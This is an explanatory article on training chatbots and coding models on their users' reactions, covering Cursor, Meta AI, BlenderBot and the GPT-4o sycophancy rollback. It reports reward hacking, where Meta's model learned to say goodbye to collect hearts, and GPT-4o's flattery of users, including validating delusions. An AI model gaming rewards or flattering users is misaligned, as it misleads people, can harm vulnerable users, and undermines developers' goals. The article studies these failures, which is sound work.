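# Training AI products on feedback from their own users

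## How a product's users become part of its training

Some companies train their AI models on users' reactions. Chatbot users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a heart, and programmers accept or ignore a suggested line of code. The company turns those reactions into training data for the next version of the model, which it then releases to the same users. This cycle is a deployment feedback loop. Its cadence, the time between releases, ranges from hours in some products to months in others.

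The code editor Cursor quickly turns its users' reactions into training data. Its completion model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next each time she types a character or moves her cursor, and the editor displays the prediction as a suggestion if the model is confident enough. Cursor logs whether she accepts it by pressing the Tab key, and trains the model on her reaction along with those of other users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a company post, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that rolling out a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A programmer who accepts a suggestion in the morning may therefore be using a model trained partly on that choice by the afternoon. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, she can opt out of training by turning on Privacy Mode, but if she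 turns it off, the company may store and train on her prompts, code and editor actions.

When Jain wrote, most providers of language models trained them on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid labellers, and released a new named model every few months. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the conventional model as "a static artifact" that gains nothing from use after release. The difference between a static model and a continually updated one is partly a matter of degree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in roughly the year after launch, all under the same name.

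Paid annotators answer every question they are given and follow written guidelines. But those guidelines contain the researchers' idea of a good answer. Drawing on their work at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that this idea may differ from what everyday users want. Users supply real requests and reactions at no extra cost, but most never rate anything, and some try to trick the model.

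### The six stages

Whatever the product, a loop of this kind has six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | A user's request and the current model | An answer or suggestion |
| Log | What the user does next | A record of the request, the output and the reaction |
| Turn into reward | The records | A number for each output |
| Update the weights | The outputs, their numbers and the current model | A candidate model |
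| Test | The candidate and the version now in use | Scores, and a decision |
| Release | A candidate that passed | The model that users get, whose outputs begin the next round |

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the full cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, and reports that it takes about five hours. In practice the stages overlap. For example, a company may test a candidate by releasing it to a few users.

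### Weights, checkpoints and post-training

A language model generates text in tokens, which are chunks of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities are called its weights, or parameters. Modern models have billions to trillions of them, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on language-model training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, which a company can test, release, or restore if a later checkpoint turns out badly.

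Pre-training, mostly on text from the web, gives a model its fluency and general knowledge. Post-training turns it into a product. In OpenAI's account of ChatGPT, post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. User feedback usually enters as one of these reward signals, alongside others for correctness or safety. How much each signal counts matters a good deal. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of what was true or good for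 them.

### From a reaction to a reward

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that the company interprets as a judgement. Cursor's engineers, for instance, track whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The terms have no settled definitions. Han and colleagues call heart reactions implicit, although a user who taps a heart is plainly judging the answer.

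Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, since every displayed suggestion gets some response, but someone has to interpret it. A programmer may accept a suggestion because it is right, or because it is close enough to be worth correcting. The accept rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, counts both as successes.

When users react to every output, a fixed rule can convert their reactions into rewards, with a positive number for an accepted suggestion and a negative one for a rejected suggestion. Users rate chat responses too rarely for this, so a company can instead train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a conversation and a response and predicts how a person would judge the response. The reward model can then score any number of responses that no user has rated or even seen. Training then optimizes the chat model for predicted approval, so any error in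 the prediction becomes part of the training goal.

### From a reward to new weights

In reinforcement learning the model goes by the name of policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Policy-gradient methods adjust that rule directly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces them to one expression for the change in the weights:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

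The symbol s stands for the situation (a prompt, or the code around the cursor), a for the output, θ for the weights, and πθ(a | s) for the probability the model gives that output in that situation. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), makes the output more likely. Ψ is a score for how good the output was. Training moves the weights in the gradient's direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

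Single scores are noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline, or typical reward, from each one. One way to get a baseline is to have the model answer the same prompt several times and compare each answer's reward with the average of the others. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, each good answer scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each bad one scores 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. This is rarely possible in a live product, because the user sees only one answer and there is no way to find out how she would have reacted to another. *CLaaS* (2026), a proposed system for training agents while they are in use, therefore learns from single attempts. Jackson and colleagues, whose data also come from live use, report that they need large batches to detect progress despite the noise.

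The policy-gradient calculation requires outputs from the same version of the model that is about to be updated. Data that meet this condition are called on-policy, and the need for them is a large part of why some companies want to update their models often. Once the weights change, the reactions a company has already collected are to an older version of the model. The company can reuse them by weighting each old output by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. Lambert warns that updates can become destructively large when this ratio is far from 1, and PPO, a widely used algorithm, limits the ratio for that reason. The company can also release the new checkpoint to users and collect fresh reactions, which Cursor built its infrastructure to do quickly.

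Too much training on one reward can also damage a model. Lambert uses the term over-optimisation for the case in which a model learns so much from a given reward that it gets worse at things outside the training data. The standard protection is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training, the reference model. The quantity to maximise becomes

reward − β · KL(πθ ‖ πref)

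where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the price of moving. In practice the trainer compares the two models on text that the new one has written. Suppose the new model gives a reply a probability of 0.20 and the reference gives it 0.05. The logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses about 0.14 from its reward. The model can still change, but only where the reward covers the cost. Lambert adds that many developers have dropped the penalty when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers. In a loop with many rounds the choice of reference also matters: if each round takes the previous release as its starting point, the penalty restrains each step and places no limit on the distance that the steps cover together.

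### Tests before release

A candidate checkpoint must then pass a set of tests, called the release gate, before users get it. Offline evaluations run the candidate on fixed sets of problems, with no users involved. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the model. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

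### Training is not memory

Many assistants also keep notes about a user, which people easily mistake for training. A memory feature stores text, such as the user's profession or a preference for short answers, and adds it to the model's context, the material the model reads before it replies. This doesn't change the model's weights. The user can delete a note, and it affects only her own conversations, whereas an update to shared weights affects everyone who gets the new checkpoint and contains no separate entry for her feedback.

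Agents can improve through memory alone. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents whose weights are frozen and who receive feedback only after a task ends. The weakest feedback is a single bit indicating whether the database ended up in the correct state. *CLaaS* argues for changing the weights instead, because context is limited and transient. Memory and weight changes can also interact. OpenAI found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

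### Earlier loops

Recommender systems were training on their users' behavior well before chatbots were. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that keeps training after deployment. One queue carries users' actions, such as clicks and likes, and another carries the data on which the model based each recommendation. A program matches the two using a key unique to each request, and must store some records for days because a user may buy an item long after seeing it. The matched examples go straight into training. Most of the model consists of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent something such as a user or video. The system copies recently changed embeddings to the live service every minute or so. The weights of the shared neural network change more slowly, so copying them daily is enough.

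Liu and colleagues simulated different update intervals on a public advertising dataset. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% with no updates, 79.66% with an update every five hours, and 79.80% with one every half hour. These gains are small, but in a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training raised AUC by 14 to 18% on each of seven days, so the benefit evidently depends a great deal on the product. ByteDance updates quickly because people's interests shift from one minute to the next, whereas Cursor wants fresh data because the model itself has changed. Liu and colleagues remark that patterns in language, unlike people's interests, hardly change over centuries.

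In August 2022, Meta tried this feedback loop in public with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters. The website was open to adults in the United States who accepted its terms, and they could use a checkbox to withhold any conversation from the shared data. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 of these conversations from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users gave feedback, but they gave a thumbs up or down to only about 4.5% of the bot's messages. Roughly 30% of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations.

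The users' ratings were of mixed quality. When crowdworkers judged the same messages, they called 90% of the liked ones good, compared with 82.5% of the unrated ones. They also said that more than half of the messages users had marked as nonsensical were good. A reward model trained on 94,428 user ratings predicted human judgements with 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on 22,928 crowdworker ratings reached 88.8%. The comparison favours the second model because crowdworkers also labelled the test examples. Still, adding the users' ratings to the crowdworkers', after filtering out unreliable raters, raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

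Xu and colleagues then used the reward model and a safety classifier to label the bot's messages as good or bad, and trained the model to produce more good messages and fewer bad ones. They repeated this twice, each time adding new responses from the improved model. The share of responses that crowdworkers called good rose from 85.3% to 88.7%, then 90.9%, then 94.4%. When the team put the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, on the public site, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for its predecessor. These figures come from only 957 conversations in total. However, in trials on a smaller version, training on the reward model's labels slightly reduced the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations, from 64.2% to 59.8%, until the team added examples of how to decline a topic.

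All three rounds of training used one collection of public conversations, so the feedback loop with users had run only once. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) has the words "continually learns" in its subtitle, with a footnote explaining that the model is trained in successive large batches and does not update online.

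## Training a chat model on ratings: thumbs, hearts and reward models

After BlenderBot 3x, Meta trained its mass-market chatbot, Meta AI, on users' reactions. Han and colleagues give the fullest public account of how a company does this. Meta AI users can press and hold a message to attach a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, used its predictions to train a chat model, and tested that model on live users. Like the BlenderBot work, the study covers a single round of training on feedback.

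### Choosing the signal

The team wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to read as approval, and connected to lasting satisfaction. They tested how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down related to retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after her first day. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of retention changed with each reaction, holding fixed other factors such as how many prompts the user sent on her first day. A first-day heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

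These differences are modest. If 40% of users stay, an 8% rise in the odds brings that to about 42%. They are also only correlations. Someone who already likes the chatbot is more likely to give hearts and come back, so a model that collects more hearts won't necessarily keep users longer. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they had the strongest link with retention and because users tended to give them to warm, encouraging answers, though they admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

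### Predicting hearts

Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so a classifier trained on raw traffic could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The team therefore built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label y, which was 1 if the response got a heart and 0 otherwise.

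The reward model, P[Love], is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, whose output layer the team replaced with one that gives a single probability, p. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. For example, if the model gives a message a 10% chance of getting a heart, the loss is 2.30 if the message gets one and 0.11 if it doesn't.

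The team tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after the training data ended. It scored a message with a heart above one without 85% of the time. The team then had ten versions of the chat model answer the same 10,000 prompts. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta had tested each version on users. Han and colleagues conclude that a company could use such scores to stop a release that users would like less.

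That is impressive, but none of the ten versions had been trained to score well on P[Love], and a predictor that works on ordinary models can fail on one trained to maximise its score. P[Love] also predicts hearts rather than judging answers, and it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. It sometimes gave correct refusals low scores because users seldom reward refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

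### Three rewards at once

The chat model was a Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Han and colleagues trained it for helpfulness, safety and hearts, with a separate reward model and set of prompts for each. The helpfulness and safety reward models were trained on annotators' comparisons of answers, and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every run. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

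For each prompt, the chat model wrote four responses, and the reward model picked the best one in the user's place. An update then made that response more likely, subject to a KL penalty.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
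| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Hearts per message, live | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the first answer's score minus the second's. The aggressive version's score fell by 0.25, which means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate version's fell by 0.07, which corresponds to about 52%. Both estimates rest on a reward model's scores for a fixed set of prompts, and users may have noticed a larger or smaller difference.

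### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least one million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. P[Love] had ranked the versions correctly but overestimated the gains, with average scores that had risen by 18% and 33%.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good at earning hearts. Han and colleagues report 0.034 for the moderate version and about four in a billion for the aggressive one. Their calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users rather than prompts. One user sends many prompts, and someone who gives one heart is likely to give others, so a million prompts provide less information than a million independent trials would, and the reported p-values are too small.

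This matters for the smaller effect, because a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the moderate version. If clustering within users made the variance of the difference just 17% larger than the team assumed, the p-value would reach 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The aggressive version's result would stay significant until the variance was about nine times larger. Another Meta team avoided the problem in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), when testing the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They compute one engagement figure per randomised unit over a week, so that a talkative user's messages are not counted as independent evidence.

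Even the large effect is small in absolute terms. An increase of 28% on a base of 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points, whereas the retention analysis used steps of 10 points. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, at the rate the regression found, the aggressive version would have raised the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. If it made people more loyal, the cause must be something other than the hearts.

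The extra hearts came mostly from role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

### Learning to say goodbye

Meta AI users often respond to a friendly farewell with a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chat model learned to end conversations. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, the model replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye in response to a series of unclear messages.

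This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Han and colleagues report visible hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat itself. But more than half of the increase in "bye" had already happened at the moderate version's lower weight, so a pattern can spread widely before any single conversation looks odd.

The goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, adding the word to another 2% of responses raises the total by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, or from closing remarks that did not use the word. The team limited the problem by trying several weights and choosing a low one. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high, because in the weighted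 sum they used, enough predicted hearts can make up for a lower helpfulness score.

### What a missing rating means

P[Love] treated every message without a heart as a negative example, yet most people who like an answer simply carry on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the difficulty in one line:

Y = Y* · T

Y is 1 if a reaction was recorded, Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, and T is 1 if she was disposed to react at all. Each is otherwise 0. A reaction appears only if both Y* and T are 1. A missing reaction may come from a satisfied user who never reacts, a dissatisfied user who never reacts, or a dissatisfied user who would have reacted to a better answer.

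Suppose users like half of all answers and give hearts to 0.1%. They still like 49.95% of the answers without a heart, so a missing heart is almost no evidence that an answer is bad. A model trained on such data learns how messages with hearts differ from ordinary messages, rather than how good messages differ from bad ones.

How readily users react also depends on the situation. For example, Wang and colleagues note that people copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoy it. The chance of a reaction is the chance that the user likes the answer multiplied by the chance that a user who likes it reacts. A chat model can raise the first chance by giving better answers and the second by saying goodbye, which creates the moment when people give hearts.

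Wang and colleagues propose estimating the two factors with separate networks and training the reward model on the first alone. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities of the hidden cases are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the logs contain only the product, and a high chance of liking with a low chance of reacting can produce the same record as the reverse. To test the method, they took datasets with known labels, hid most of the positive ones according to made-up reaction rates, which real users may not follow, and checked whether the reward model recovered the original labels.

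Collecting more ratings does not fix this kind of error. *CleanRM* (2026) splits the expected training loss on recorded ratings into the loss on correct ratings plus an extra term whose size depends on ρ(x), the probability that the rating of example x is wrong. If ρ were the same for every example and below one half, a reward model would become less confident but would still rank answers in the right order. When errors are concentrated in one kind of answer, such as justified refusals, the model ranks answers in the wrong order, and more ratings of the same sort only make it more confident in that order.

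### Who reacts, and when

Hearts on Meta AI cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. People who use the chatbot for these purposes therefore influence P[Love] far more than people who ask it to check a spreadsheet, although both groups use the trained model.

Nie and colleagues tried five signals from users of Meta's AI characters: whether the user continued within ten minutes, gave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or wrote a comment. They trained a model to predict each signal and concluded, for several reasons, that such models are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tend to skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and to reward the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs scores long answers above useful questions. Users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes,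 which teaches flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. The proportion of positive ratings differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict ratings by recognising the activity. It also gives too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns, which the latest answer did not cause.

The team became more cautious after testing the twelfth version of their model. A reward model for user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, while one for internal testers' traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement depth (average use among people who used the characters at all) fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Their main reward comes from paid annotators' choices. They use predicted thumbs-ups and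 continuations only to help rank candidate answers for the model to imitate.

This conclusion is stricter than that of Han and colleagues, who used predicted hearts directly, though at a low weight. The two studies agree on the mechanism, as both found that ratings clustered at the ends of conversations. But their products differ and neither team tested the other's method, so it is unclear from these studies whether a low weight is enough protection.

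Other biases come from what users want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that had "disempowerment potential", meaning the assistant might distort a person's beliefs or take over their judgement. Among rated exchanges, those flagged as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The comparison covers only people who chose to rate, and it does not show whether they later regretted the advice. It does suggest that rewarding thumbs-up would encourage potentially disempowering responses.

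Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found a cruder version of the same problem in public chat logs. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The team read them and found that some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A company that trains on all positive feedback would reinforce those answers too.

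### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a reward model, but it needs a user or annotator to compare two answers to the same prompt. To see why, take the quantity

r(x, y) = log [πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

which measures how much likelier the answer y to prompt x has become since training began. As before, πθ is the model in training and πref the frozen reference. If y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l the one she rejected, the DPO loss is

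−log σ(β · r(x, y_w) − β · r(x, y_l))

The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for an optimally trained model, β · r equals the answer's true reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term would require summing over every possible answer. When both answers respond to the same prompt, the term is the same for each and cancels in the subtraction. With a single thumbs-up, there is no second answer to subtract, so the term remains.

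Side-by-side choices show which of two answers a user prefers, which a rating of a single answer doesn't. In Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, a user asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. Companies can do the same inside their own products, as OpenAI does in its A/B tests. The results still depend on who is choosing. As Liu and colleagues point out, people visit Chatbot Arena to evaluate models, and their conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and badly defined tasks than everyday ones.

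Comparisons make it easier to tell what a rating refers to. When a user chooses between two answers to one prompt, the earlier conversation is the same for both, so only the answers can explain the choice. A single rating may reflect the prompt, the user's mood or an earlier reply. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single ratings instead of comparisons. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels predicted preferences only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But the labels came from annotators who had judged every pair, so the experiment doesn't capture the bias that arises when users choose whether and when to rate.

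Annotators disagree as well, particularly about taste. Nie and colleagues had three people judge which of two replies was more engaging. Their reward model matched one randomly picked annotator's choice 59.0% of the time before training and 60.2% after. On pairs where all three agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training on single judgements had improved the model, but those judgements were too noisy to measure the improvement reliably.

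### Learning from single ratings

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO to learn from single labels without a reward model. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In DPO, the rejected answer acts as that point. KTO replaces it with z₀, the average of r over the model's own outputs, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. Each rated answer then has a value:

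- for a good answer, σ(β · (r − z₀))
- for a bad answer, σ(β · (z₀ − r))

Training increases these values. Suppose the probability of a thumbs-up answer was 0.05 under the reference model and is now 0.20, so that r is 1.39. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 0, the answer's value has risen from 0.5 to about 0.535. If the model's outputs in general have moved equally far from the reference, z₀ is also 1.39 and the value is back at 0.5. The value therefore rises above 0.5 only if the answer's probability, relative to the reference model, has increased more than that of the model's typical output. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

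Products rarely collect equal numbers of good and bad ratings, and KTO corrects for this by weighting the rarer kind more heavily. With one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times the weight. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good examples and still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. Hearts are about a hundred times rarer than good examples at that one-to-ten ratio. They also provide no real negative examples, because you can infer little from a missing heart, so KTO is better suited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

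Across models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In a test closer to product data, the team kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on full pairs. The margins of error, nearly 4 points each, overlap, so the safer conclusion is that KTO without pairs did no worse than DPO with them. These labels, too, came from curated datasets. Product logs contain more errors, but KTO partly limits their effect because an example that the model already scores as extremely good or extremely bad has almost no effect on the update. That protects the model from many mislabelled ratings, but it also means that correct ratings that are hard to learn have little effect.

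A company that skips the reward model loses a way to check a candidate model before release. KTO also learns only from the answers people rated, and an earlier version of the model usually wrote those.

### Feedback in users' own words

People who never press a rating button may still write "that's wrong" or ask the same question again. Several teams have tried to use these messages as ratings. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. About 82% expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves around 1% for praise. Most of the messages without explicit feedback were new requests. Some of the negative ones were complaints about correct refusals.

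Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They annotated 109 conversations by hand, some also from WildChat, and counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. This broader definition probably explains much of the difference. Whoever builds the dataset must decide whether a follow-up such as "could you label the y-axis?" is a complaint about the first chart or just the next step in the work.

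At scale, a language model makes that decision. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort messages into positive, negative and no feedback, but its labels matched theirs only 55% of the time when it labeled whole conversations. They then used KTO to train two small models on the detected feedback. After training on feedback from Chatbot Arena conversations, Vicuna-7B stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer, harder ones. Training on WildChat feedback made Vicuna slightly better on MT-Bench and slightly worse on WildBench. Mistral-7B, which started much lower, improved from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench and from −19.0 to 11.7 on WildBench with the WildChat data.

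Complaints carry more information than a negative rating, so the team also had GPT-4o-mini use them to rewrite the answers that users had complained about. Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench when trained to imitate rewrites of WildChat answers, compared with 6.19 when trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts. On WildBench, however, Mistral scored 31.8 with the rewrites and 56.2 with the fresh answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may hurt when a prompt already says exactly what the user wants. Much of the gain in these experiments came from imitating a stronger model, which would have helped without any user feedback.

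Some of the noise comes from the chat interface. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies barriers that make it hard for users to express a correction and check that the system acted on it. Users who cannot tell whether their feedback had any effect have little reason to phrase it carefully.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It trains models on real conversations, using both the user's written feedback and their longer history, and reports clear improvements over strong baselines, including on reasoning tasks. It measures success for each individual user, so a complaint about length or tone is valid evidence even if most people would disagree. The paper predicts major gains from a continually updated model that learns from its own users, but its experiments use a fixed set of conversations and do not test such a model.

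## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

Meta tried its heart reward on a sample of users, whereas OpenAI released an update trained partly on thumbs ratings to everyone at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and a longer post-mortem on 2 May that supplies most of the technical detail. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described events inside the company in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously.

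### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This was quick because it did not change the model's weights, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

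Much of the flattery was comic. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes another user, who begged ChatGPT to stop after it told them "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". Some of the flattery was dangerous. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which the model applauded acute psychotic episodes. OpenAI itself says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. People shared these examples because they were striking, and neither of OpenAI's reports gives a figure for how often such responses occurred.

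Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI internally called the withdrawn version HH and replaced it with GG, a version from late March. GG was also sycophantic, but less so. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that, Altman wrote, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have removed GG's gains in maths, science and coding as well as the flattery.

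Altman and other executives had also received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to HH, which was in use for only a few days. The new thumbs reward may have contributed to the flattery in April, but the flattery had started before HH and continued after it.

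### How a new reward could tip the balance

HH combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but accepts that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

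OpenAI has not described how it turned ratings into rewards. It presumably trained a reward model to predict the ratings, as Meta did with hearts.

An invented example shows how such a signal can change what a model learns. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two:

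| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With a 20% weight on thumbs, training makes the candid answer more likely. With 30% it favours the flattering one, weakly at first, but over many updates a weak preference adds up. If the primary reward favours candour by d and thumbs favour flattery by g, the flattering answer wins once the weight on thumbs exceeds

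d / (d + g)

Here that is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%.

Changes that pass their tests individually can still fail when combined. With the same numbers, suppose the company adds two new signals, each with a weight of 15%, and both score these answers the way thumbs ratings do. The candid answer still scores higher if the company adds only one signal, but the flattering answer scores higher if it adds both, because together they carry 30% of the weight.

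The primary reward can also lose influence while its weight stays the same. If new training data include many prompts on which the primary reward barely distinguishes candour from flattery, d gets smaller. If d is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the threshold falls from 29% to about 17%, and some thumbs weights that were safe no longer are. Fresher data might have had this effect, but that is a guess. OpenAI has not explained how memory or fresher data weakened the primary signal, or what that signal measures.

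### How much of it was the thumbs?

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have played a part. It published neither its reward weights nor an ablation, in which a developer retrains a model without one of the changes and measures the difference. Testing every combination of the three changes would have taken eight rounds of post-training, since each change can be present or absent.

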